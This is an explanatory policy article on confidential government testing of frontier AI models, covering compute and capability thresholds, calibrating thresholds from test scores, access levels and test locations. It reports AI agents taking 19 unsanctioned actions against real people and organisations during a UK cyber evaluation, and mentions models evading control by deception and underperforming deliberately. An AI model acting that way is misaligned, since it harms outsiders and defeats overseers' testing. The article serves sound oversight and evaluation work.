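# Confidential government testing of frontier AI models: how results could set thresholds, and what may be published

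## Why governments test AI models in confidence

In confidential testing, a government examines an AI model, usually before its release, and agrees with the developer not to disclose everything it learns. The tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does this work in the United Kingdom. In the United States, a testing centre in the Commerce Department does it. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became CAISI. By October 2026, it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

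Testing an unreleased AI model requires the developer and the government to share sensitive information with each other, so each has a reason to ask for confidentiality first. Officials want to know whether the model crosses a danger threshold, for instance whether it could enable a person with modest computing skills to attack a hospital's network. The developer wants to keep secret the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), its training methods, and perhaps the fact that the model exists. To write a realistic test, officials draw on knowledge of how attacks work and who mounts them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work, describes such knowledge as often highly sensitive.

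### Compute and capability

Governments have set the threshold for danger in two units. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI processor that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 of these processors running for a week, or about 20,000 running for half a year.

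The other unit is ability. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, rather than what its developer normally lets it do. Some evaluations are sets of questions with a marking guide. Others are what security professionals call "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find text hidden in a target computer system. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as a score on cyber-attack tasks, above which a rule applies. UK AISI eventually wants to attach a set of evaluations to every such threshold and decide in advance which results count as above it.

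Unlike a count of operations, a capability score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full ability, through tools, prompting, repeated attempts or further training. This effort is called elicitation. If testers make little effort, the model may score below the threshold even though a determined user could get far more out of it. UK AISI did not claim that its own methods came close to the most a well-motivated attacker could achieve, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

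### Why lawmakers chose compute first

Lawmakers began by measuring the computation used to train models, rather than the capabilities that worry them, mainly because of timing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that tying scrutiny to particular capabilities would be more direct. But developers and governments often learn of a capability only once the model exists, or even after its release, and by then someone may have misused the model or stolen it.

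A compute threshold involves no such delay. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, using a rental price they call rather optimistic, and companies plan runs of that size carefully. A developer can estimate the total compute from the model's architecture and the amount of training data before training starts. A rule can therefore take effect while the model is still in training, for example by requiring protection against theft of the weights.

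Outsiders can measure compute too. A company that rents out processors knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data. A government could therefore in principle check a developer's compute figure without exposing trade secrets. A capability test is more intrusive because somebody outside the company has to use the model. In practice, however, Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American, European and British arrangements all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

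*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators defined the frontier by compute, an input to a model, instead of by the model's observed effects, largely because compute was easy to measure and so easy to turn into policy. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because a regulator who has to act before training ends has no effects to observe.

Heim and Koessler see only a limited role for compute. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss (a measure of its error during training and testing), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these three links is reliable. Some abilities appear to improve suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well their targets can defend themselves. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve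 a closer look, and that capability evaluations should then help determine which precautions a developer must take.

### Executive Order 14110 and the turn to capability tests

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined the models of concern, "dual-use foundation models", chiefly by capability (Federal Register, 2023). Such a model performed at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. For example, it might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets, or evade human control by deception. A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

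The order lacked a measurement to go with this definition. It directed the Commerce Department, through the federal standards institute NIST, to produce testing guidelines within 270 days, and it left the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would bring a model under the reporting rules. Until the Secretary did so, an interim threshold applied the rules to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which suggests that the drafters did not think equal amounts of compute meant equal danger.

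Developers of these models had to report to the federal government, not to the public. They had to describe any current or planned training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find a model's flaws and dangerous behaviours. Until NIST published its guidelines, those results had to include any tests a company had run on whether its model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, use software to influence events, or replicate itself.

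President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That ended the American reporting threshold, but the European Union has kept its own compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

By then the link between training compute and capability was also weakening. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives three reasons. Developers and users can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. They can build software around it that gives it tools and lasting memory. They can also compress abilities that once needed a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. Ansari suggests an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. These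 figures are illustrative, not measured, but the effect is real, and the rule does not count computing done after training.

Developers were meanwhile writing capability thresholds into their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which require stronger security and tighter deployment controls for models that cross a threshold. According to UK AISI, 27 countries and the European Union recognised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit that governments had a role in defining thresholds, and the institute began work on its own thresholds. In June 2026 the United States returned to the issue of thresholds with Executive Order 14409, which relies on a classified test of cyber capability. Compute remained relevant to testing, since UK AISI used its correlation with capability as one way to decide which models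 to examine.

### Five things that may be secret

The move from counting operations to testing abilities creates more to keep secret. A compute rule needs a number from the developer. A capability rule needs access to the model and a set of tasks, and it produces findings that may themselves be sensitive. People who argue over whether government testing is "secret" may have any of five different things in mind:

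- The model: its weights, design and training methods, and before launch sometimes its name or existence. UK AISI gives a code name to each main AI company and another to each pre-release exercise.
- The test tasks: the questions, target systems and marking guides, together with the prompts and tools that testers use for elicitation.
- The threshold: the amount of compute, or the score, at which a rule applies.
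- The result: what the model scored, or what the testers concluded in words.
- The decision: what the government or the developer did because of the result, such as allowing a release, delaying it, limiting who gets access, or doing nothing.

A government can publish some parts of its testing and withhold the rest. Executive Order 14110 had a public threshold, but the test results went to officials. In October 2026 the company Scale AI, a partner of CAISSI, published results from DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, but withheld the questions. It announced that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of them correctly. The new American framework was more closed than either at that time. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had not released the framework, so the public did not know which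 models it covered.

Publishing one item can still reveal another. Suppose a government announces scores and decisions but keeps its threshold secret. If a model that scores 40% goes on general sale and one that scores 55% on the same test does not, any reader can guess that the threshold lies between the two scores.

### Confidential and classified

Two kinds of restriction apply to these five things. Confidential information is information that one party shares with another under a duty not to disclose it, which a contract or a statute imposes. Classified information is narrower. A state restricts it on national-security grounds to people with clearance, that is, people whom the state has vetted and approved. (The American government also uses "Confidential" as the name of its lowest grade of classified information, which is a separate usage.)

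Confidentiality and classification differ in who can lift the restriction. When a developer gives a testing institute its training records in confidence, the institute's duty protects the developer, which can usually still publish the records itself. Only the state can release a classified threshold. A company with cleared staff might know the exact threshold but be unable to tell its customers, and a company without cleared staff might not know how close its own model is to the threshold.

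### The grounds for secrecy and the public's interest

Governments and developers have three reasons for withholding information about tests. The most intuitive is that some technical details are dangerous, because a full account of how a model broke into a system is also a set of instructions for repeating the attack. On 2 December 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they did not say which systems were affected, presumably to avoid directing attackers to them.

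Governments also test in confidence to protect trade secrets. Testers who work on an unreleased model may learn its design, training methods and weaknesses, which competitors would like to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much more outside scrutiny of AI companies but accepts that many details relevant to safety and security are "legitimately confidential".

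Keeping a test valid is another reason to withhold its tasks, even when they contain nothing dangerous. If the questions circulate, they can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they become good at those particular questions, and that governments therefore need their own tests. Disclosing the threshold could also make results less reliable. Heim and Koessler observe that a developer might adjust its model's score on a specific benchmark to escape a rule without much change in what the model can do, and this is presumably easier if the developer knows the passing mark.

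The public still has an interest in knowing about these tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that people outside the companies bear the risks of these systems but can do little to examine them. They often cannot tell from public information under what conditions a test took place, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad finding. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect greater transparency to improve accountability, competition and public trust, and call their approach "trust but verify". An Associated Press story published by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, compares AI testing with car testing, in which US government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national safety standards.

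The cryptography announcement shows how outsiders can be left without the details they need to assess their own risk. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the NSA spoke of a "significant threat" to encryption, while the joint statement said that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Both descriptions may well be accurate, but a bank deciding how soon to replace its encryption could not check either against its own systems, because the agencies had not named the affected systems or given a timetable for the upgrades they urged.

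## How test results can be turned into a compute threshold

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are round numbers, and it is fair to ask why danger should begin at either. Test results could provide a basis for choosing a threshold. If a government knows the training compute of the models it tests, it can estimate how much compute a model needs to reach a dangerous score and set the threshold below that amount. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly recommends using capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. It rejects them as the main trigger for a pause in AI development because they can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

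### The method and a worked example

The calibration has six steps:

1. Test a range of models of known training compute on one set of tasks, under the same conditions.
2. Plot each score against the logarithm of compute, so that equal distances along the axis stand for equal multiples, and fit a line.
3. Choose the score that counts as dangerous.
4. Read off the compute at which the line reaches that score.
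5. Divide that compute by a safety margin.
6. Lower the threshold as algorithmic efficiency improves, that is, as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

In an invented example, models trained with 10^25 FLOP complete 20% of a set of cyber-attack tasks, and the score rises by 20 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Officials decide that 70% is dangerous. Reaching that score from 20% takes two and a half tenfold increases, so the matching compute is 10^27.5, or about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP. A tenfold safety margin lowers the threshold to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, at which a model should score about 50%.

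One year later, developers can reach the same score with less compute, so the threshold should fall to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if efficiency improves 3× a year, 5.3 × 10^25 at 6×, and 5.3 × 10^24 at 60×. If officials leave the threshold unchanged, efficiency gains use up the tenfold margin in about 25 months at 3×, 15 months at 6×, and less than seven months at 60×. After that, a model could reach the dangerous score without crossing the threshold.

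The choice of the danger score matters about as much. Scores on this test rise 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so ten points correspond to a factor of about 3.2. If officials chose 70% when danger actually began at 60%, they would set the threshold at 3.2 × 10^26 instead of 10^26. That error is as large as a year of efficiency gains at the slowest of the three rates.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a threshold that a model crosses by helping an amateur build a biological weapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases their ability to cause severe harm. Someone has to put a number on "meaningfully" and decide which weapons count. Testers then have to find tasks that stand in for the real activity, or run trials in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends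 that experts agree on the dangerous level while designing the test, because a dispute at that stage does far less harm than one over a finished result. In its example, a model crosses the threshold if it can write malicious code and move through a network from the inside, with a high probability that standard security software will not detect it.

Developers already use safety margins of this kind. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they express the margin either in months or in "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Either measure can be converted into the other. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold margin lasts the leading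 developers about 11 months.

A straight line is only an approximation, since no model can score below 0% or above 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the test becomes too easy. Such a curve through two points of the invented example, 20% at 10^25 and 40% at 10^26, reaches 70% at about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with 3.2 × 10^27 for the straight line. The difference is smaller than the margin, but it comes entirely from the choice of curve.

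### How fast the threshold should fall

The figure of 3× a year goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on standard collections of text, and started from a known formula for a model's loss, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. To represent progress, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grew exponentially with the publication date. This treats each year's better methods as equivalent to a larger model and more data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

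Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their uncertainty grew as they revised the work. The first version gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, while the final version, presented at the NeurIPS conference, gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a yearly fall by a factor of about 1.5 to 64. The estimate covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, but not post-training, the later work that makes the model better at particular tasks or at reasoning.

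Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, worked with Google DeepMind researchers on the 2025 estimate of 6×. Here Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

In this equation, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Compute and methods usually improve together, so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers therefore estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which raised capability as much as using about six times more compute would have (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

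This calculation depends on twelve models, four in each of three families. The Llama 2 models alone imply about 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20×, a difference the researchers could not explain. Their overall range is 1× to 50×.

The highest figure comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of capability levels, the author tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level and measured how fast this minimum fell. The median across levels was 16× a year. An average using the author's own weights gave 57×, which the title rounds up to 60×.

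The weighted average depends heavily on one capability level, where the apparent rate was about 30,000× a year, compared with 2× at another level. Leaving out the 30,000× level and keeping the other weights would reduce the average from 57× to about 25×. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter argued that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44× and an unchanged median of 16×, and the commenter withdrew that claim. Other objections were not resolved. Newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, which uses computation that the training figure excludes. The author and the commenter disagreed less about forecasts than about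 method. For the year to September 2026, the author expected the compute needed to match one leading model to fall about 20-fold, and the commenter expected about 13-fold.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay that gives only its author's views, reviews these estimates and settles on about 10× a year, including post-training. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". For example, the 2024 study wrongly treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, which might have made its estimate as much as nine times too fast.

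| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Stated range | Invented threshold after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | about 1.5× to 64× | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, newsletter | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| MIRI, author's overall view | Catching up with earlier models | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.6 × 10^25 |
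| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with earlier models | about 60× | none given | 5.3 × 10^24 |

Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly later developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. These later developers can learn from the first developer's example and sometimes train on its model's output. The two studies by Ho and colleagues mainly measure how much developers gain from improved methods when training at a given scale. A regulator needs both rates, but at different times. Before any model has reached the dangerous score, progress at the frontier determines how much compute the first one will need. Once a model has reached it, the catch-up rate determines how soon smaller developers can follow, and the threshold may have to fall much faster.

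Efficiency may also not improve at a constant yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compare older and newer ways of building language models. The transformer, the design used in today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. This change of design accounted for 72% of the estimated efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, and a better balance between model size and data accounted for most of the rest. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the estimate for modern models is a long extrapolation, across about five more tenfold increases in compute. If the finding holds, though, better methods make the fitted line steeper as well as shifting it, so a regulator cannot simply divide last year's threshold by a standard number.

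For planning, 10× a year seems more defensible than 3×, which leaves out post-training, or 60×, which depends heavily on one capability level. But the ranges are so wide that regular retesting would help more than a better estimate. If officials refit the line every six months, they need an assumed rate only for the months in between. How often they may change the legal threshold depends on the powers each government has given its regulators.

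### What breaks the fit

The most predictable error comes from weak elicitation, which makes models look safer than they are. Suppose the testers in the invented example get scores 10 points lower from every model than a determined attacker would. The true line then reaches 70% at 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold is about three times too high. A 20-point shortfall eliminates the whole tenfold margin. Testing more models does not help, because the error is in the same direction each time.

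Uneven elicitation is worse. If testers know how to get the best from older, smaller models but have had only a few days with the newest one, the line will look too flat. With a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 20, it would reach 70% at about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly seven times the compute. Ho and colleagues warned in 2025 that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its attempts) and how much computing the model may do while answering. Testers can hold these constant across models to make the comparison fair, but the same settings do not always bring out each model's full ability.

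Post-training and inference compute (the computing a model does while it answers) weaken the link between training compute and score. Commenters on the MIRI post noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored about 50 on an index of general ability when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not. In Epoch AI's review, individual post-training methods produced gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute, and early reasoning models produced gains equivalent to about 10 times more on some science and mathematics tests. A tenfold gain equals the entire margin in the invented example. Testers could partly account for these gains by setting a budget for each attempt and fitting a separate line for each budget, but they would then have to decide how much an attacker could afford to spend.

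Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, causes a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example described in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The usual compute count covers only the small model's training, so a distilled model can be far above the fitted line. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for that reason, while MIRI kept them because developers will always use existing models to build new ones. A researcher studying the effect of compute may reasonably leave them out, but if a regulator does so, the line will fit the remaining data more closely and no longer describe some of the models the rule is supposed to cover.

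Specialised models also deviate from the line. The 2025 study found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and lower on one that involved images. Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted on the image benchmark. A threshold for cyber risk should therefore be based on scores on cyber tasks, not on a general index. Even then, it may miss a model built mainly for hacking.

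All of this is harder to detect with few data points. Only a handful of developers train models near the frontier, and the officials in the example may have tested nothing larger than 10^26 FLOP. To predict the compute at which models become dangerous, they would then be extending the line to about 30 times more compute than they had tested. The Llama results suggest such a prediction is unreliable, because the estimated value of extra compute, k, ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across three model families from one company.

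Many developers do not disclose their training compute either. MIRI had to leave out o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, because it lacked a good compute figure, although o1 was probably the first model to reach one of the levels in the analysis. Mistaken entries for two models had pushed an early version of the result to about 200× a year. A government could get better figures than outside researchers, because a developer may share in confidence what it would not publish. The government would still rely on the developer's word, and Ansari points out that a developer might avoid a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or splitting its training across reporting boundaries.

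A government that calibrated a threshold this way could publish it without revealing the test. Readers couldn't work out the danger score, the slope of the line or the size of the margin from the number 3.2 × 10^26, because many combinations of the three give the same answer. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had derived the number carefully or picked it first and justified it afterwards.

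### The case against using compute alone

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on the developer's size, the model's cost, its measured properties, and its impact, such as the number of users. They recommend choosing the quantity that matches the rule's purpose. If lawmakers want to prevent people from misusing a dangerous capability, test results match that purpose directly. Training compute is a measure of cost, and they advise against using it alone.

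Its objections differ in how well calibration can answer them. Models that work with text, images or other kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, but a regulator could fit a separate line for each kind. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency make thresholds out of date, so the regulator would need to refit the lines often. The shift of computing from training to inference, and the difficulty of accounting for distillation and synthetic data, are more serious because they weaken the relationship between training compute and test scores on which the method depends. Calibration cannot answer the remaining objection, that compute does not reflect how a model is released. If two models have the same training compute and the same score, but anyone can download one while the other runs on a service monitored for misuse, the downloadable model is probably riskier. A line on a graph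 of score against compute cannot separate them, because both models sit at the same point.

Heim and Koessler answer objections of this kind by proposing to use compute only to decide which models get tested, a purpose for which they think no other measure is as suitable. Bommasani and colleagues more reluctantly conclude that compute thresholds, "if [they] are used at all", may work best as an initial filter. Both sides therefore agree that compute alone should not determine what a developer must do.

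Heim and Koessler count ease of verification among the strengths of compute, but Bommasani and colleagues observe that an outsider can repeat a capability test, whereas checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. Which check is easier depends on who is doing it. A cloud provider already has the usage records, while a testing institute with access to the model can repeat a test without entering a data centre. The California report also warns against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them. An earlier New York rule on AI allowed this, and many companies concluded that it did not apply.

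The report concedes that nobody has settled which evaluations are trustworthy enough to carry legal consequences. It suggests that the work of the American and British testing institutes could help settle the question.

### A compute line, a capability line and a two-stage rule

A regulator could use the calibrated compute threshold alone, the danger score alone, or both, using compute to decide which models to test and the score to decide which models come under special rules. Three hypothetical models show how the results differ when the compute threshold is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the danger score cutoff is 70%.

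| Invented model | Training compute | True score | Compute line alone | Capability line alone | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized general model | 5 × 10^26 | 54% | Special rules apply | No special rules | Tested, then no special rules |
| Large general model | 5 × 10^27 | 74% | Special rules apply | Special rules apply if tested | Tested, then special rules apply |
| Distilled model | 8 × 10^24 | 72% | Missed | Special rules apply if tested | Never tested, so missed |

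The compute line can apply before training ends, but on its own it wrongly classifies the mid-sized model as dangerous. The capability line classifies all three models correctly, but only if someone tests all three well. A government would need access to every model that might be dangerous, including many from developers it has never heard of.

The two-stage rule keeps the early warning and spares the mid-sized model from unnecessary restrictions. It also allows a wider safety margin in the compute threshold, because a harmless model that crosses a low threshold faces only a test instead of costly rules. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the options as of March 2025. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP was above the frontier, where new capabilities are hard to predict. A threshold of 10^25 was at the frontier, where models might already be dangerous.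 A threshold of 10^24, below the frontier, would be the most cautious but could create unnecessary regulatory burdens. A two-stage rule strengthens the case for the lower figures, as long as testers can properly examine all the models that cross the threshold.

The distilled model still falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 5.3 × 10^24, as a 60× yearly gain would require after one year, would catch it, but would also catch a great many ordinary models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* suggests a better remedy. It would judge a system on several measures and assign it to the highest tier that any one of them indicates, so that compute sets "a floor, not a ceiling". High compute alone would be enough to bring a model in for testing, but a model with low compute could also be tested if it scored strongly on a public coding benchmark, or if there was evidence that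 a developer had distilled it from a model already under special rules. This closes most of the gap in the two-stage rule, provided that the government learns of the model and that the developer, or whoever else holds it, gives testers access.

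## How to run a test when developer and government both keep secrets

A government needs trustworthy scores for unreleased models to set or apply a threshold based on test results. But the developer will not share its weights, and the government will not share tasks that may be dangerous or end up in a later model's training data.

An ordinary test puts one of these secrets at risk. If officials send their questions through the developer's interface, the questions reach the developer's servers in readable form. If the developer gives officials the weights instead, it can no longer control who copies them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside testers have long been protected by contracts and by "zero-logging" arrangements, under which the developer keeps no record of the questions. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026)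 warn in *Double Blind Evals* that questions can still leak by accident, citing research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark data.

### The agreement and the access it grants

Outside testing is often voluntary, so an evaluation begins with an agreement, which the developer can refuse. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

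The agreement has to specify which version of the model the testers get, what they may do with it, how long they have, and who may see or publish the results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists protections that a developer can ask for in return, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and a rule that each tester sees only the information their role requires.

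What testers can conclude depends heavily on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can send it prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also gives them some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives them the whole model, including its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and its gradients (which show how small changes to its parameters would affect its output).

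Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access with different amounts of background information to define three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What testers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), broad topics in the training data, an outline of the safeguards | Whether the model has obvious dangers, with only basic assurance about the rest |
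| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning, token probabilities and the responses of safety filters | AL1 information, plus tool settings and detailed methods of the developer's own tests | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards hold |
| AL3 | White-box, including custom fine-tuning methods and direct access to safety filters | AL2 information, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | Probably the most accurate estimate, including signs of hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance |

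Black-box testing is limited because rare answers take many attempts to find. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous one-token answer once in a thousand attempts. Testers who can only read answers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, while testers who can see token probabilities can read its probability from a single attempt. Longer answers are harder to assess this way because a model can express the same instructions in many different words.

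Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with this extra access could use token probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. They still consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers, because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements, to address most of the remaining risk.

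AL3 is less familiar. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on closed models, whereas Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators get direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests. Both may be right, since Trask and colleagues add that such access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, including its own employees. AL3 seems largely untested for government institutes without those ties.

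Time also limits what testers can learn. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues include that minimum in AL1. But UK AISI and Apollo, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones, repair a tool that fails, or repeat a surprising result. Deeper access, such as access to token probabilities, can make up for some of the lost time because testers need fewer attempts to get a precise answer. Extra documents help less because testers have little time to read them.

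### Why testers ask for fewer safeguards

A model that refuses to write malicious code gets the same score as a model that cannot write it. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also ask the developer to switch off its classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. NIST (2026) reported in May that developers frequently provided models with reduced or no safeguards to CAISI.

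A capability threshold should be based on the score without safeguards, because safeguards can fail. A user may find a prompt that gets around them, and someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Testers can measure the safeguards separately by running the same tasks on the version that has them. If a hypothetical model completes 60% of the tasks without safeguards and 5% with them, the safeguards are working well against the method of attack tested, though perhaps not against a better one. To help with safeguard testing, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, with details of their design and known weaknesses.

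A model without safeguards is also more dangerous to test, so the test environment has to contain the model as well as keep outsiders out. UK AISI disclosed that during a cyber evaluation in late July 2026, AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its cyber classifiers. UK AISI said that none of the attempts caused real-world harm, but it changed its evaluation protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

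### Where the test runs

The choice of location determines which side gives up control of its secret, and therefore whom each side has to trust.

| Arrangement | What the developer must trust | What the government must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access through an interface | The testers, not to misuse the model or reconstruct its design from its answers | The developer, not to keep the tasks and to supply the agreed model |
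| Testing at the developer's site | The testers, not to take away documents or trade secrets | The developer, not to record the tasks or interfere with its own machines during the test |
| Weights moved to a classified facility | The government, to prevent theft and to delete the weights afterwards | The developer, to supply the right weights and software that works properly |
| Secure enclave | The chip manufacturer, the service that checks the enclave, and any code it could not inspect | The same, plus the developer if the developer also runs the cloud service |

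Remote access is the easiest to arrange and protects the weights best, but it protects the government's test tasks least. Testing at the developer's site makes it safer to show testers sensitive documents, which they can read in a supervised room without taking copies. It does little to protect the tasks, since they still run on the developer's machines.

In a classified facility, officials can use tasks that they would never send to a company, but the developer has to rely on the government's security. The facility also needs enough processors to run the model, which is a serious demand as frontier models grow beyond trillions of parameters. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI's renegotiated agreements allow testing in classified environments. This does not necessarily mean that developers move the weights there.

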